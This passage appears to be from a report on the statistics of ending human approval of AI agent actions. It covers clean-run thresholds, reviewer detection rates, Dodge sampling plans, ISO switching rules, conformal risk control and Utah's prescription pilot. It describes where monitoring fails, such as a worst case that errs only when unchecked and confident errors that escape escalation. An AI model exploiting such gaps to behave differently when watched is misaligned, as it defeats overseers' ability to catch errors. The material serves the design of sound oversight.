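Taneja and Weber (2026) use this formula in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* to criticise a common rule that ends approval after ten clean cases. Both work for Pheo, which sells software that holds an AI agent's actions until a person approves them. After ten clean cases, the error rate could still be as high as 25.9%, because a system that is wrong that often has a 5% chance of getting ten in a row right.

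Ten clean cases are too few to distinguish a system that never errs from one that errs a quarter of the time. The 25.9% figure does not mean that a quarter of the system's future decisions will be wrong, or that the next one has that chance of being wrong. The best single estimate of the error rate from ten clean cases is zero. Someone who started out thinking every error rate equally likely would put the chance of an error on the next case at one in twelve, or 8.3%. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that their own product still has a default of ten.

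### Allowing for errors that reviewers miss

The formula assumes that somebody would have noticed any error. If reviewers catch only a share *d* of errors, a case produces a justified rejection with probability d × ε, and the shop needs

N = ln δ ÷ ln(1 − dε)

cases without a rejection. The detection rate has a large effect:

| Detection rate, *d* | N for ε = 5% | N for ε = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 149 |
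| 60% | 99 | 249 |
| 13.6% | 440 | 1,100 |

Collecting this evidence takes longer with hurried reviews than with careful ones. If a careful three-minute review catches 60% of errors and a hurried one-minute review catches 13.6%, the 99 careful reviews needed take about five hours, while the 440 hurried reviews needed take more than seven.

The corrected formula relies on several assumptions:

- Reviewers catch each real error with the same probability *d*, which the shop has measured separately, for example with seeded errors.
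- Someone checks every rejection, so that rejections of correct drafts do not count as errors.
- The cases are independent of one another and resemble those the system will handle alone.
- The system stays the same throughout.
- The shop chose N before it started counting.

Using the low end of the range for *d* is the cautious choice. For clerks who caught 60 of 100 seeded errors, the low end was about 50%, which raises N for a 5% tolerance from 99 to 119.

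The shop also has to define a clean case. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its date range or target. The approval rate is 100%, yet the system would repeat the mistake every time if it worked alone. The shop should therefore count a draft as an error if a clerk had to correct anything that matters.

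Vets and plant inspectors have the same problem when they try to show that a disease or pest is absent. The usual method, described in a review of cattle disease surveillance by Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), is to assume that the infection is present at a chosen low level and calculate how likely it is that every test in the sample would come back negative. That level corresponds to ε, and the sensitivity of the test corresponds to *d*. All the formulas for this purpose in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* allow for tests that miss infected animals. *Update of general guidelines for statistically sound and risk-based surveys*, written for the European Food Safety Authority by Lázaro, Parnell and colleagues (2025), also counts the inspectors' training and experience as part of the method's sensitivity. An organisation that ends approval on the basis of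 a clean log, without measuring *d*, applies a lower standard than these guidelines set for plant inspectors.

Taneja and Weber call the underlying problem selection. The record covers decisions made under review, but the organisation needs to know how the system will do without it, and they know of no way to work that out from the record alone. Measuring *d* supplies the missing information about reviewers, but not about how other people will react once review ends. For example, more customers may send false claims if they learn that the shop automatically pays every claim under £100.

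### Starting again after each rejection

In Taneja and Weber's system, a rejection sets the count back to zero, so the agent needs N clean approvals in a row. With s = 1 − ε as the chance that a case is right, the expected number of reviews before that happens is

(1 − s^N) ÷ ((1 − s) × s^N).

A system with a 5% error rate takes 392 reviews on average to reach 59 in a row without an error. At a 10% error rate, a run of 29 takes 202 reviews, and at 2%, a run of 149 takes 965. Taneja and Weber accept that several hundred approvals are practical only for frequent, minor actions.

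A more serious fault of restarting is that any system that is sometimes right will eventually pass. Under the formula, a system with a 5% error rate has a 5% chance of passing on one attempt, but the restart rule allows unlimited attempts. A system with a 10% error rate, twice the limit, needs about 5,000 cases on average to get 59 in a row without an error. At 300 small refunds a day, that would take about 17 days.

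Poor reviewers make this worse, because the shop stops asking clerks for approval sooner when they miss more errors. If the system's true error rate is 5%, the shop promotes it after an average of 392 cases when reviewers catch every error, 168 when they catch 60%, and 73 when they catch 13.6%.

A better rule is to set the number of cases in advance and allow a few errors. For a 5% limit, the shop can promote a system that makes at most one error in 93 cases, or at most three in 153. Both give the same 95% confidence as no errors in 59, but a good system is more likely to pass. One with a 1% error rate has a 55% chance of making no errors in 59 cases and a 93% chance of making three or fewer in 153. If the system fails, the shop should find and fix the cause before testing again, since repeating the test until the system passes would have the same fault as the restart rule.

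### Bayesian and sequential methods

Bayesian methods keep using earlier cases after an error. They begin with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible error rates, and update it after each case. Suppose clerks have checked 100 refunds thoroughly and found one error, on the 60th. Under the restart rule, the shop has 40 clean cases and needs 19 more. With a prior that treats all error rates as equally likely, the probability that the rate is below 5% is about 96%. Taneja and Weber mention this option but prefer simple counts, which an auditor can reproduce from the log.

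The hard part is justifying the prior, because a manager who starts out confident needs very little evidence to support promotion. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, uses a cautious method called *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits this belief.

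Such methods are demanding. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that each additional failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed. It also found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence gains nothing from testing, because even good results eventually lower that confidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) showed that records which do not distinguish false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. The shop should therefore record whether each error was a wrong payment or a wrong refusal.

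Sequential methods let the shop check the evidence after every case and end approval as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the shop wants to rule out an error rate of 5% or more and hopes the true rate is about 1%. It starts with a score of 1. After each correct case it multiplies the score by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04, and after each error by 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 0.2. Each multiplier is the probability of that result at a 1% error rate divided by its probability at a 5% rate. The shop ends approval if the score reaches 20.

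If its cases are independent, a system with an error rate of 5% or more has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the shop keeps watching. A system that makes no errors needs 73 cases instead of 59 because the shop is free to stop at any time. An error cancels the progress from about 39 clean cases rather than restarting the count. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, the shop would use rates of 3% and 0.6% in the calculation and need 123 cases without a rejection.

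This score is closely related to a test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. Wald's test also has a lower limit, at which the tester rejects the system. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes modern versions that stay valid no matter when the tester stops, and notes that nobody had yet applied them to evidence for governance decisions. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, have since used one to certify the reliability of groups of AI agents. In their experiments, the test wrongly certified a system at most 4.71% of the time.

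Whichever method the shop uses, it should count a case only after enough time has passed for the shop to reasonably have learned the outcome. If customers usually take three weeks to complain about a wrong refusal, a lack of complaints about yesterday's refusals does not yet show that they were right.

### Related cases and many classes

Errors often cluster. Suppose the shop's 59 clean claims came from ten product recalls, and the system gets the claims in each recall either all right or all wrong. The shop then has only ten independent cases, so it again can't rule out an error rate of 25.9%. It should count each recall as one case, or sample claims from more products and weeks.

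Dependence between cases increases the evidence needed when it produces clusters like the recalls. Such clusters are the most likely form of dependence where one misread rule or file format affects many cases. Taneja and Weber's claim that dependence can only increase the evidence needed is slightly too strong, though, because Salako and Zhao found that assuming independence is sometimes the cautious choice.

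Judging many classes of action at once also raises the chance of wrongly passing at least one. Taneja and Weber calculate that with 100 classes, each tested at 95% confidence, about five will pass wrongly and there is a 99.4% chance of at least one. This worst case assumes that every class has an error rate exactly at its limit. If only ten of the 100 were that bad, the organisation would still wrongly pass at least one about 40% of the time. To reduce this risk, the organisation can divide the 5% risk among the classes. δ then becomes 0.05% for each, and the number of clean cases needed for a 5% error-rate limit rises from 59 to 149.

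Pooling similar classes to reach the required number sooner works only if their error rates are similar. In the supplier example, the error rate was 0.5% for payments to regular suppliers and 8% for payments to new ones, so a pooled record made up mostly of payments to regular suppliers would provide little evidence about payments to new ones.

### Choosing the tolerated error rate

A low error rate can still produce many errors. At a rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions produce five errors on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. Taneja and Weber therefore advise organisations to start from the number of failures they can accept over a period. If the shop pays 27,000 small refunds a quarter and can accept 30 wrong ones, its error limit is 0.11%. It then needs 2,695 error-free cases, or about nine days of refunds, if clerks catch every error. If they catch 60% of errors, it needs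 4,493 cases, or about 15 days.

The cost of errors can also set the limit. As explained earlier, a review is worth its cost if p × d × L > c, where *L* is the loss from an error and *c* the cost of a review. Since p × d is the rate at which reviewers catch errors, the company can be 95% confident that review no longer pays after

N = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − c ÷ L)

cases without a rejection. For supplier payments, with a loss of €300 and a review cost of €2, that is 448 cases.

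The detection rate, *d*, drops out of this formula because poor reviewers make the record less informative but also make the review less valuable, and the two effects cancel. The company can therefore learn from its log alone that a review isn't worth paying for. It still needs *d* to know how many errors are getting through. If many are, it should improve the review or the system before it considers removing the approval step.

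### Classes that never lose approval

By the same formula, an agent that could delete a €5 million database would need about 7.5 million actions without a rejection to justify ending approval. No company will collect that record, and a single change to the system in the meantime could make much of it irrelevant. Jarmak concludes that even a record without failures cannot justify giving an action more autonomy if failures are so rare and serious that the organisation could never observe enough cases.

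Taneja and Weber build this into their system. It sorts an agent's actions into 33 classes, and 13 of them always require human approval, whatever their record. These include deleting data, reading passwords, changing who has access to a system, running code from the internet and releasing software to live systems. For the other 20 classes, they suggest limits of 10% for work such as editing documentation, 5% for ordinary typed commands and 2% for changes to business logic. An organisation with more to lose from a bad command should set lower limits.

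Their argument for the permanent list is that a clean record doesn't make an unrecoverable action recoverable. This is convincing for deleting the only copy of a database, but less so for releasing software, because a team can release a new version to a few users first and withdraw it within minutes if something goes wrong. Classes should be narrow enough to separate a small release that software can undo, which may earn promotion, from one that permanently changes customers' data, which should not.

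If reviewers catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands, requiring human approval permanently leaves most of the risk in place, so the organisation also needs backups and limits on what the agent can access.

### Published promotion rules compared

*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes four tiers of autonomy for AI agents that help test and release software. At the lowest tier, an agent only makes recommendations. Once 85% of 30 recommendations are accurate, it can act with human approval. After 50 actions with 90% agreement from the people approving them, it can act alone within narrow limits, such as undoing a release that has reached no more than 20% of traffic. After 100 deployments with a 95% success rate and no policy violations, it can act with full autonomy, subject to continuous auditing and an off-switch.

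In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) divide an agent's work on each skill into consecutive batches of equal size. To move up a tier, the agent's correction rate in the latest batch must be below a set limit and lower than it was three batches earlier. If there is a reliable automated measure of quality, enough outputs must pass that too. A person must then authorise the promotion, which the system records. The paper does not specify the batch size or the limit.

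A third rule ends approval once people approve about 95% of proposals without changes. Jarmak found the rule in a practitioner's article and points out that no measurement supports the figure.

The table shows the highest error rate that each record leaves possible at 95% confidence, if reviewers catch every error:

| Rule | Record that just passes | Highest rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ten clean approvals | 0 errors in 10 | 25.9% |
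| Baqar and colleagues, to acting with approval | 4 errors in 30 | 28% |
| Baqar and colleagues, to narrow autonomy | 5 disagreements in 50 | 20% |
| Baqar and colleagues, to full autonomy | 5 failures in 100 | 10% |
| The same step, policy violations only | 0 violations in 100 | 2.95% |
| Weber and Taneja | For example, 0 corrections in a batch of 20 | 13.9% |
| 95% approved without changes | For example, 1 change in 20 | 21.6% |

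The weak evidence for the first promotion in the four-tier system does little harm, because people still approve every action afterwards. Evidence matters more for the move to narrow autonomy, which rests on 50 cases and on agreement with approvers, who may be agreeing out of habit. At that tier, the narrow limits on what the agent can do provide more protection than its track record does.

A system that meets the requirement of no violations in 100 deployments could still have a violation rate of 2.95%. At that rate, a team that releases software 20 times a day could have a violation about every other day. If the team's checks catch only 60% of violations, the possible rate rises to 4.9%. Baqar and colleagues' eight-week case study ended at the narrow-autonomy tier and reports partly simulated results, so it did not test the rule for full autonomy.

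Weber and Taneja's requirement that corrections fall has different weaknesses. An agent that never needed correcting would fail it, because its correction rate cannot fall below zero. An agent that isn't improving can pass by luck. With batches of 20 and a constant correction rate of 10%, the latest batch will have fewer corrections than the earlier one about 39% of the time. Corrections also fall when reviewers get tired. Weber and Taneja recognise this and recommend monitoring reviewers and periodically seeding errors. Their pilot used an AI model to score the quality of 40 to 60 outputs at a time and did not test the promotion rule.

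The recorded authorisation is still worth copying. It stops the system from promoting itself and makes a named person responsible for judging the evidence, though it adds no evidence about the error rate. That person can ask about things the counts leave out, such as whether the cases were typical. In their design, the system takes autonomy away automatically when quality drops, without such authorisation.

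### When the system changes

A record of clean cases is evidence about only the version of the system that produced it. Jarmak warns that changing the model, its instructions or the software around it reopens the question of whether approval can end. An organisation may not notice a change, because a supplier can update a model without renaming it. It should therefore log the exact version used for each decision and, where the supplier allows it, keep using a fixed version.

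In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much they could learn about a new model from an earlier model's logs. They gave the new model the recorded inputs from 99 tasks that the earlier model had carried out on a computer. When rerun, the earlier model reproduced all its own actions exactly, but the new model did not reproduce a single task. The researchers therefore could not determine from the old logs how risky the new model was. This doesn't show that the new model was worse, since two models can reach the same correct result by different steps.

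Ending approval is also a change, and the log may lack the evidence to judge it. If a clerk stops an agent at the third step of a task, nobody learns what the agent would have done at the fourth. Zhao and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which a new rule would refuse risky actions and let the agent try again. They had logs of 7,200 tasks, but none contained a refusal. From the logs, they could tell only that under one version of the rule the agent would do harm in between 10% and 45% of tasks, which left unclear whether it would stay within the 25% limit. They restored the computer to its state just before each action the rule would have refused and let the agent continue from there. This gave an estimate of 15.8%, close to the 16.5% they measured in live runs. They had to rerun only the 41% of tasks in which the rule would have refused an action. A larger log of the same kind would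 not have settled the question, because it would not have contained any refusals either.

Evidence about simple decisions is easier to carry over to a new model. When the shop gets one, it can run the old and new versions on the same past claims. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the old error rate plus the rate of disagreement. If the shop has shown that the old version's error rate is below 2%, and the two versions agree on all 149 randomly chosen claims, the shop can be at least 90% confident that the new version's error rate is below 4%. To show that it is below the original 2% limit, the shop would need a separate record for the new version.

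Evidence from an old setting can also count for something in a new one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example for self-driving vehicles that move to an area with fewer difficult situations. With conservative Bayesian methods, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old area replaced about 120 in the new one. That ratio depends on the assumptions, including that the new area is easier, and the old evidence would count for less after a move to a harder area. A shop that starts selling abroad, with receipts in languages the system has rarely seen, will probably need to have its clerks review those claims again and start a new count.

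## Replacing full review with samples and escalated cases

Once a shop's clerks have found no errors in 59 refunds, they can check a random share of refunds instead of every one, or only the claims the AI system is unsure about. They can return to full review if errors reappear. Factories have had rules for easing inspection in this way since the 1940s.

### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Harold Dodge, one of the founders of statistical quality control, published the best-known rule in 1943 for goods coming off a production line. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out its two steps:

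1. Check every item until *i* items in a row are free of errors.
2. Then check only a random fraction *f* of the items. At the first error, return to step 1.

Suppose a constant share *p* of items is wrong, errors are independent of one another, and checkers catch and correct every error in the items they check. In the long run, the average share of items they check is

F = f ÷ (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

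and the share of all items that are wrong and get through is p × (1 − F).

If the shop sets *i* at 59 and *f* at 10%, and the system is wrong on 1% of refunds, F is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.553), or 16.7%. Clerks check about 50 of the 300 small refunds a day, and the share of wrong refunds falls from 1% to 0.83%. On average, full checking lasts for 81 refunds, and sampling then lasts for about 1,000, or a little over three days, before clerks find an error. In Mayureesawan's simulations, the long-run formulas were very accurate for runs of at least 2,000 items, which is about a week of small refunds.

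Removing a sixth of the errors is a modest gain. The plan is more useful when the system gets worse, because clerks then find errors sooner and spend more time on full checking:

| Error rate, *p* | Average share checked | Wrong refunds that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 13.0% | 0.44% |
| 1% | 16.7% | 0.83% |
| 2% | 26.8% | 1.46% |
| 3.5% | 47.6% | 1.83% |
| 5% | 69.6% | 1.52% |
| 10% | 98.2% | 0.18% |

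The last column never rises above about 1.8%, whatever the error rate. Dodge used this ceiling to describe a plan because the inspector may not know *p* in advance.

Dodge's plan restarts its count after every error, so a poor system will eventually pass, as it would under the restart rule for promotion. That matters less here, because passing only leads to lighter checking. A system with a 5% error rate that passes will return to full checking after about 200 refunds on average.

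### Sudden changes and missed errors

The 1.8% ceiling holds only if the error rate is constant. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a ceiling without that assumption, but for the shop it rises to 13%. In the worst case, the system gets every refund right during full checking and every refund wrong during sampling. Each round then has 59 correct refunds followed by an average of ten wrong ones. The sample catches only the last wrong one, so on average nine of the 69 refunds are errors that get through.

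Hryniewicz reports that one critic compared this case to inspection against an "evil demon" who always knows which stage the inspection has reached. A faulty AI system is unlikely to behave like that, but fraudsters might if they could tell when the clerks had switched from checking every claim to checking a sample. The shop should therefore keep the current stage secret and choose claims at random, because somebody could learn to avoid a fixed pattern such as every tenth claim.

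A sudden deterioration, for instance after a software update, is more likely. At a sampling rate of 10%, an average of ten errors occur before the sample catches one, however bad the system has become. Dodge suggested choosing *f* by how quickly the inspector needs to notice. To be 95% sure of noticing a jump to a 10% error rate within 300 refunds, the shop needs

(1 − 0.10 × f)^300 ≤ 0.05,

which gives a sampling rate of about 9.9%.

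These figures all assume that clerks catch every error in the refunds they review. If they catch only a share *d*, the plan reacts only to the errors they find, so *p* × *d* replaces *p* in the formula for *F*. The share of refunds that are wrong and get through becomes *p* × (1 − *d* × *F*).

| Detection rate, *d* | Checked if *p* is 1% | Errors left | Checked if *p* is 5% | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
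| 100% | 16.7% | 0.83% | 69.6% | 1.52% |
| 60% | 13.7% | 0.92% | 40.1% | 3.80% |
| 13.6% | 10.7% | 0.99% | 14.3% | 4.90% |

With a detection rate of 13.6%, a fivefold rise in the error rate, to 10%, barely changes the amount of checking. The manager would see clerks spending little time on full review and could conclude that the system works well. The shop would have to sample 73% of refunds to notice the rise within a day. The plan also removes fewer errors if clerks check refunds after payment, since the shop rarely gets its money back.

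Returning to full review after a single error can be disruptive, so Dodge and a colleague later proposed milder versions. In one, inspectors keep sampling after an error and return to full checking only if they find another soon afterwards. A stricter version also has them check every one of the next four items after the first error, which gives some protection if the process has just broken down.

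Decrouez and Robinson describe a version that Australia uses for imported food in *Bias-Corrected Estimation in Continuous Sampling Plans*. For higher-risk foods, inspectors check every consignment until five in a row pass. They then check 25% until another 20 pass, and 5% after that. If any consignment fails, they return to checking every one. Five passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, so the middle stage is a sensible precaution.

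Decrouez and Robinson also found that dividing failures by checks gives a biased estimate of the failure rate. The estimate is too low if the count ends with a clean run, and when failures are rare it is usually too high if the count ends with the next failure. In their simulations, with a clean run of 50 and a true rate of 0.1%, the estimate averaged 0.07% at the end of the clean run and 0.27% at the next failure. They derived a correction that removes most of this bias. A shop that uses Dodge's plan needs the same correction, or a separate random sample, before it quotes an error rate.

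### The ISO switching rules

Many organisations check work in batches, such as a day's refunds. The international standard for inspecting batches by sample is ISO 2859-1, and its third edition is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). Inspectors accept or reject each batch according to the number of faults in a sample, and the record of recent batches determines how strict the next inspection is. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts the main changes:

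- Inspection becomes tighter when two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail, and returns to normal once five in a row pass.
- Inspection becomes lighter when a running score of good results reaches 30, and a single failed batch ends this.
- Sampling stops altogether if five batches fail under tightened inspection.

Dodge's plan has no equivalent of the last rule, because it never takes a failing system out of service. It sends the system back to full checking, where clerks may spend months correcting its work.

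The 2026 edition adds a procedure for skipping randomly chosen batches from producers with a good record and has a clause on inspection errors. Although the standard comes from manufacturing, its predecessor, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999), listed records and administrative procedures among its uses. The rules apply separately to each production process, so an organisation that followed them would reasonably treat a new version of its AI model as a new process. Organisations can also ease review in phases fixed in advance, as Utah does for prescription renewals.

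### Escalating the uncertain cases

Random sampling is as likely to select a clear photograph of a broken kettle as a blurred one. The shop can make better use of its clerks' time if the system reports its confidence in each decision. The shop might then pay automatically when confidence is at least 95% and escalate the rest.

This works as intended only if the confidence figures are *calibrated*, which means that about 95% of the decisions made with 95% confidence are right. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested language models on multiple-choice questions. More confident answers were usually more accurate, but the confidence figures were unreliable. On questions that included images, all eight models were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 percentage points, and the largest gap was almost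 60 points.

A model that is well calibrated in one setting may not be in another. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested four models on recommending items from different catalogues. All four were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys, where roughly half or more of their recommendations were not in the catalogue. A shop that sets its threshold using kettles should retest it before applying it to clothes.

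Poor calibration can also waste reviewers' time. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a model classified patients' courses of treatment and people reviewed its work. When estimated from the model's own confidence, the error rate in the unreviewed cases fell below 5% only after people had reviewed 84% of patients, although the true rate fell below 5% after they had reviewed 63%. A calibrated estimate stayed close to the true rate.

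The right threshold also depends on costs. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) sets the target error rate at the cost of escalating a case divided by the cost of an error, which is 0.67% for supplier payments. This is the earlier cost test with perfect reviewers, applied to one case at a time. The ratio is therefore, strictly, the cut-off for a single payment's probability of error, and the average error rate among the payments the company does not escalate will be lower.

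A confidence threshold doesn't account for how accurate the reviewer would be. Suppose the system is right on 80% of claims with handwritten receipts, but clerks are right on only 70% of them. Escalating these claims would lower accuracy. *Learning to defer* is a family of methods that train a system to hand a case to a person when that person is likely to do better, after allowing for the cost of their time. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2020 method by Mozannar and Sontag for a single expert and later methods for several experts.

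Training such a system requires records of people's decisions on the same cases, which a silent run provides. But the records show how reviewers performed at the time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses experts whose performance changes, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses those with too many cases. Both problems are likely in a shop, where a rule learned from rested clerks could send too many claims to tired ones.

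### Setting the threshold with conformal risk control

*Conformal risk control* sets a threshold that keeps errors within a chosen limit on average, even if the system's confidence is poorly calibrated. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply it to agents that operate a mobile phone for their user. For the shop's refunds, the same procedure would be:

1. The shop chooses a limit, α, such as 1%.
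2. A separate model gives each proposed refund a risk score from 0 to 1.
3. The shop scores 999 past proposals that people have already judged right or wrong. None of them may come from the data that trained the scoring model.
4. For each possible threshold, the shop counts the wrong refunds that score at or below it, adds one, and divides by 1,000. It picks the highest threshold that keeps the result within 1%, which here allows nine wrong refunds.
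5. From then on, the system pays refunds that score at or below the threshold and escalates the others.

The extra one in the fourth step allows for the next refund, whose outcome nobody knows yet. Because of it, no threshold can meet a 1% limit with fewer than 99 past cases. In CORA, actions above the threshold go to another model, which explains the risk and recommends that the agent stop, reconsider or ask the user to confirm.

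The limit applies to wrong refunds paid automatically, as a share of all proposals. If 800 of the 999 past proposals fall below the threshold and nine of those are wrong, the error rate among automatic payments is 1.1%. If only 200 fall below it and nine are wrong, the rate is 4.5%. Feng, Du and colleagues say a 1% limit ensures that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average, which is a stronger claim than their formula supports.

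The guarantee also requires future cases to resemble past ones, as if somebody had shuffled them together. A new product line or a new kind of fraud breaks this condition. CORA partly compensates for known changes, such as a different mix of phone apps, by giving more weight to past cases that resemble current use.

The labels also have to be correct. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) makes this point about systems that turn questions into database queries, where the choice of labels determines the risk the method reports. If the people who judged the shop's 999 refunds caught only 60% of the errors, a 1% limit on the errors they found could allow a true error rate of about 1.7%.

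As in a silent run, a good average can hide poor results for one group. Suppose the system pays 1,000 refunds automatically and ten are wrong, which meets a 1% limit. If six of the ten are among 100 claims with foreign receipts, the error rate for those claims is 6%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes this gap between easy and hard questions. The shop can set a separate threshold for each group, but then it needs enough labelled cases from each one.

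How many cases people still have to handle depends on how well the score separates right outputs from wrong ones. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* cites a proof by Kotte that a system with error rate μ must escalate at least (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α) of its cases to meet a lower limit α without assumptions about the data. To cut its error rate from 4% to 1%, the shop must escalate at least 3% of claims. That minimum would be enough only if every escalated claim were an error, and real scores fall well short of this. In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026), two scores met the same 20% limit on a set of programming tasks, but one required the model to refuse 30% of the tasks and the other over 80%.

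*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) tested eleven language models with a method that makes a model question its own answer. With a threshold of 0.90, the models declined to answer 12.3% of questions, and wrong answers fell by 32.1%, from about 13 per 100 questions to about nine. The models had otherwise got 31.3% of the declined questions wrong, more than twice the share that random selection would have found. If the declined questions had been escalated to human reviewers, over two thirds would still have been ones the models could answer, and most of the wrong answers would never have reached the reviewers.

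### Confident errors and the audit sample

Escalation can't catch an error that the system makes with confidence. If the system has misread the refund policy on sale items, it may confidently refuse every refund claim for them. A skilful fraudster's claim may also look more convincing than an honest customer's, and so avoid being escalated.

Suppose the system decides 10,000 claims. It is confident in 9,000 decisions, of which 1% are wrong, and unsure about 1,000, of which 20% are wrong. Clerks review only the 1,000 uncertain decisions. Even if they catch all 200 errors there, the 90 errors among the confident decisions get through, and the shop has no record of them.

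The shop can fix this by also checking a random sample of the confident claims. A careful check of 300 would find about three errors. The shop must then weight each group's error rate by its share of all claims, which gives an overall error rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. If it pooled the 1,300 checked claims instead, it would get 15.6%.

Choi and colleagues show that this approach works even when confidence is badly calibrated, as long as the auditor samples at random within each confidence band and weights the results. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of a large set of questions correctly. Estimates of that figure from 200 checked answers were typically off by 2.5 percentage points when each band's share of the checks matched its size, and by 4.6 points when every band got the same number of checks. The equal split used too many checks on bands that contained few answers.

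Two hundred checks are enough for a rough estimate of the error rate, but too few to show that an error is rare. By the formula for ending approval, the shop needs 299 error-free cases to rule out an error rate of 1% or more. It should keep auditing after that so it can notice if claims change and its threshold stops working. It can then use the audited claims as new labelled cases to reset the threshold.

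An audit sample is a poor way to measure how well people or software detect defects. In Jarmak's example, 2% of outputs are defective, so a random sample of 100 contains about two defects, and missing one lowers the measured detection rate from 100% to 50%. Including more known defects in the sample solves this, but the auditor then has to reweight the results before using them to estimate the error rate.

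A second AI system can carry out the audit, but people still have to check some of its judgements to correct for its mistakes. Choi and colleagues calculated when this takes less human work than a direct audit. Of 56 pairings of one model with another as its judge, only six saved human checks on text questions, and none did on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet using it as the judge would have taken about four times as many human checks as auditing the answers directly. Like high agreement in a silent run, the 84% is misleading because most of the answers were right anyway.

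### From approving to watching

People who use AI agents often start to review less without a sampling plan. They stop approving each action and instead watch the agent work, interrupting when something looks wrong. In the cockpit terms used earlier, they move from management by consent to management by exception.

Anthropic looked for this change among Claude Code users in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. It also reports that interruptions rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of the agent's work.

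Anthropic suggests that experienced users oversee the agent differently, letting it run and interrupting when it goes wrong. New users who approve every step have little reason to interrupt. This explanation is plausible, and the rise in interruptions is some evidence that experienced users haven't simply stopped paying attention.

The 9% interruption rate among experienced users does not show that they oversee the agent better. Anthropic did not report what share of the agent's mistakes users stopped under either manual or automatic approval. Those interruptions could have stopped nearly all the serious mistakes or hardly any, and the same is true of rejections under manual approval. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, in which more goes wrong, and people who disliked the agent's work probably left before their 750th session. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the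 default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing the settings to suit preferences they already had.

Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when users already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

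Watching agents also becomes harder as they work for longer. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. According to studies Bainbridge cited, people can watch attentively for only half an hour when little happens. Among developers who connect to Anthropic's models directly, 87% of actions on simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic could examine those actions only one at a time, so it could not tell how they fitted into longer pieces of work.

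The agent's questions may matter more than people's interruptions. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for guidance more often than people interrupted it. Like other forms of escalation based on uncertainty, these questions miss errors the agent is confident about.

Anthropic argues against rules requiring approval of every action because they add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The poor detection rate among its own testers supports that view of routine approvals. But interrupting an agent only stops actions it has not yet taken, so a user who monitors it still needs an approval step or a technical block for irreversible actions.

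## Utah's prescription renewals: approval removed in stages

In December 2025 an AI system made by Doctronic, a telehealth company, began handling prescription renewals in Utah, according to Deseret News (2026). The state's plan removes physicians' approval in phases. At first, physicians approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. Later, they review every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy, and eventually they review only a sample. Utah has published the rules, some early results and much of the argument about them, so outsiders can judge the design.

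Normally only licensed professionals can authorise a renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can agree with the licensing regulator to suspend a state rule temporarily for one company. The terms for Doctronic are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed on 23 and 24 October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. The agreement protects Doctronic from some enforcement by the licensing regulator but leaves patients free to sue.

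### From request to pharmacy

The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. The agreement listed 192 drugs, from antihistamines to blood thinners. The Office has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat, and a headache medicine containing butalbital.

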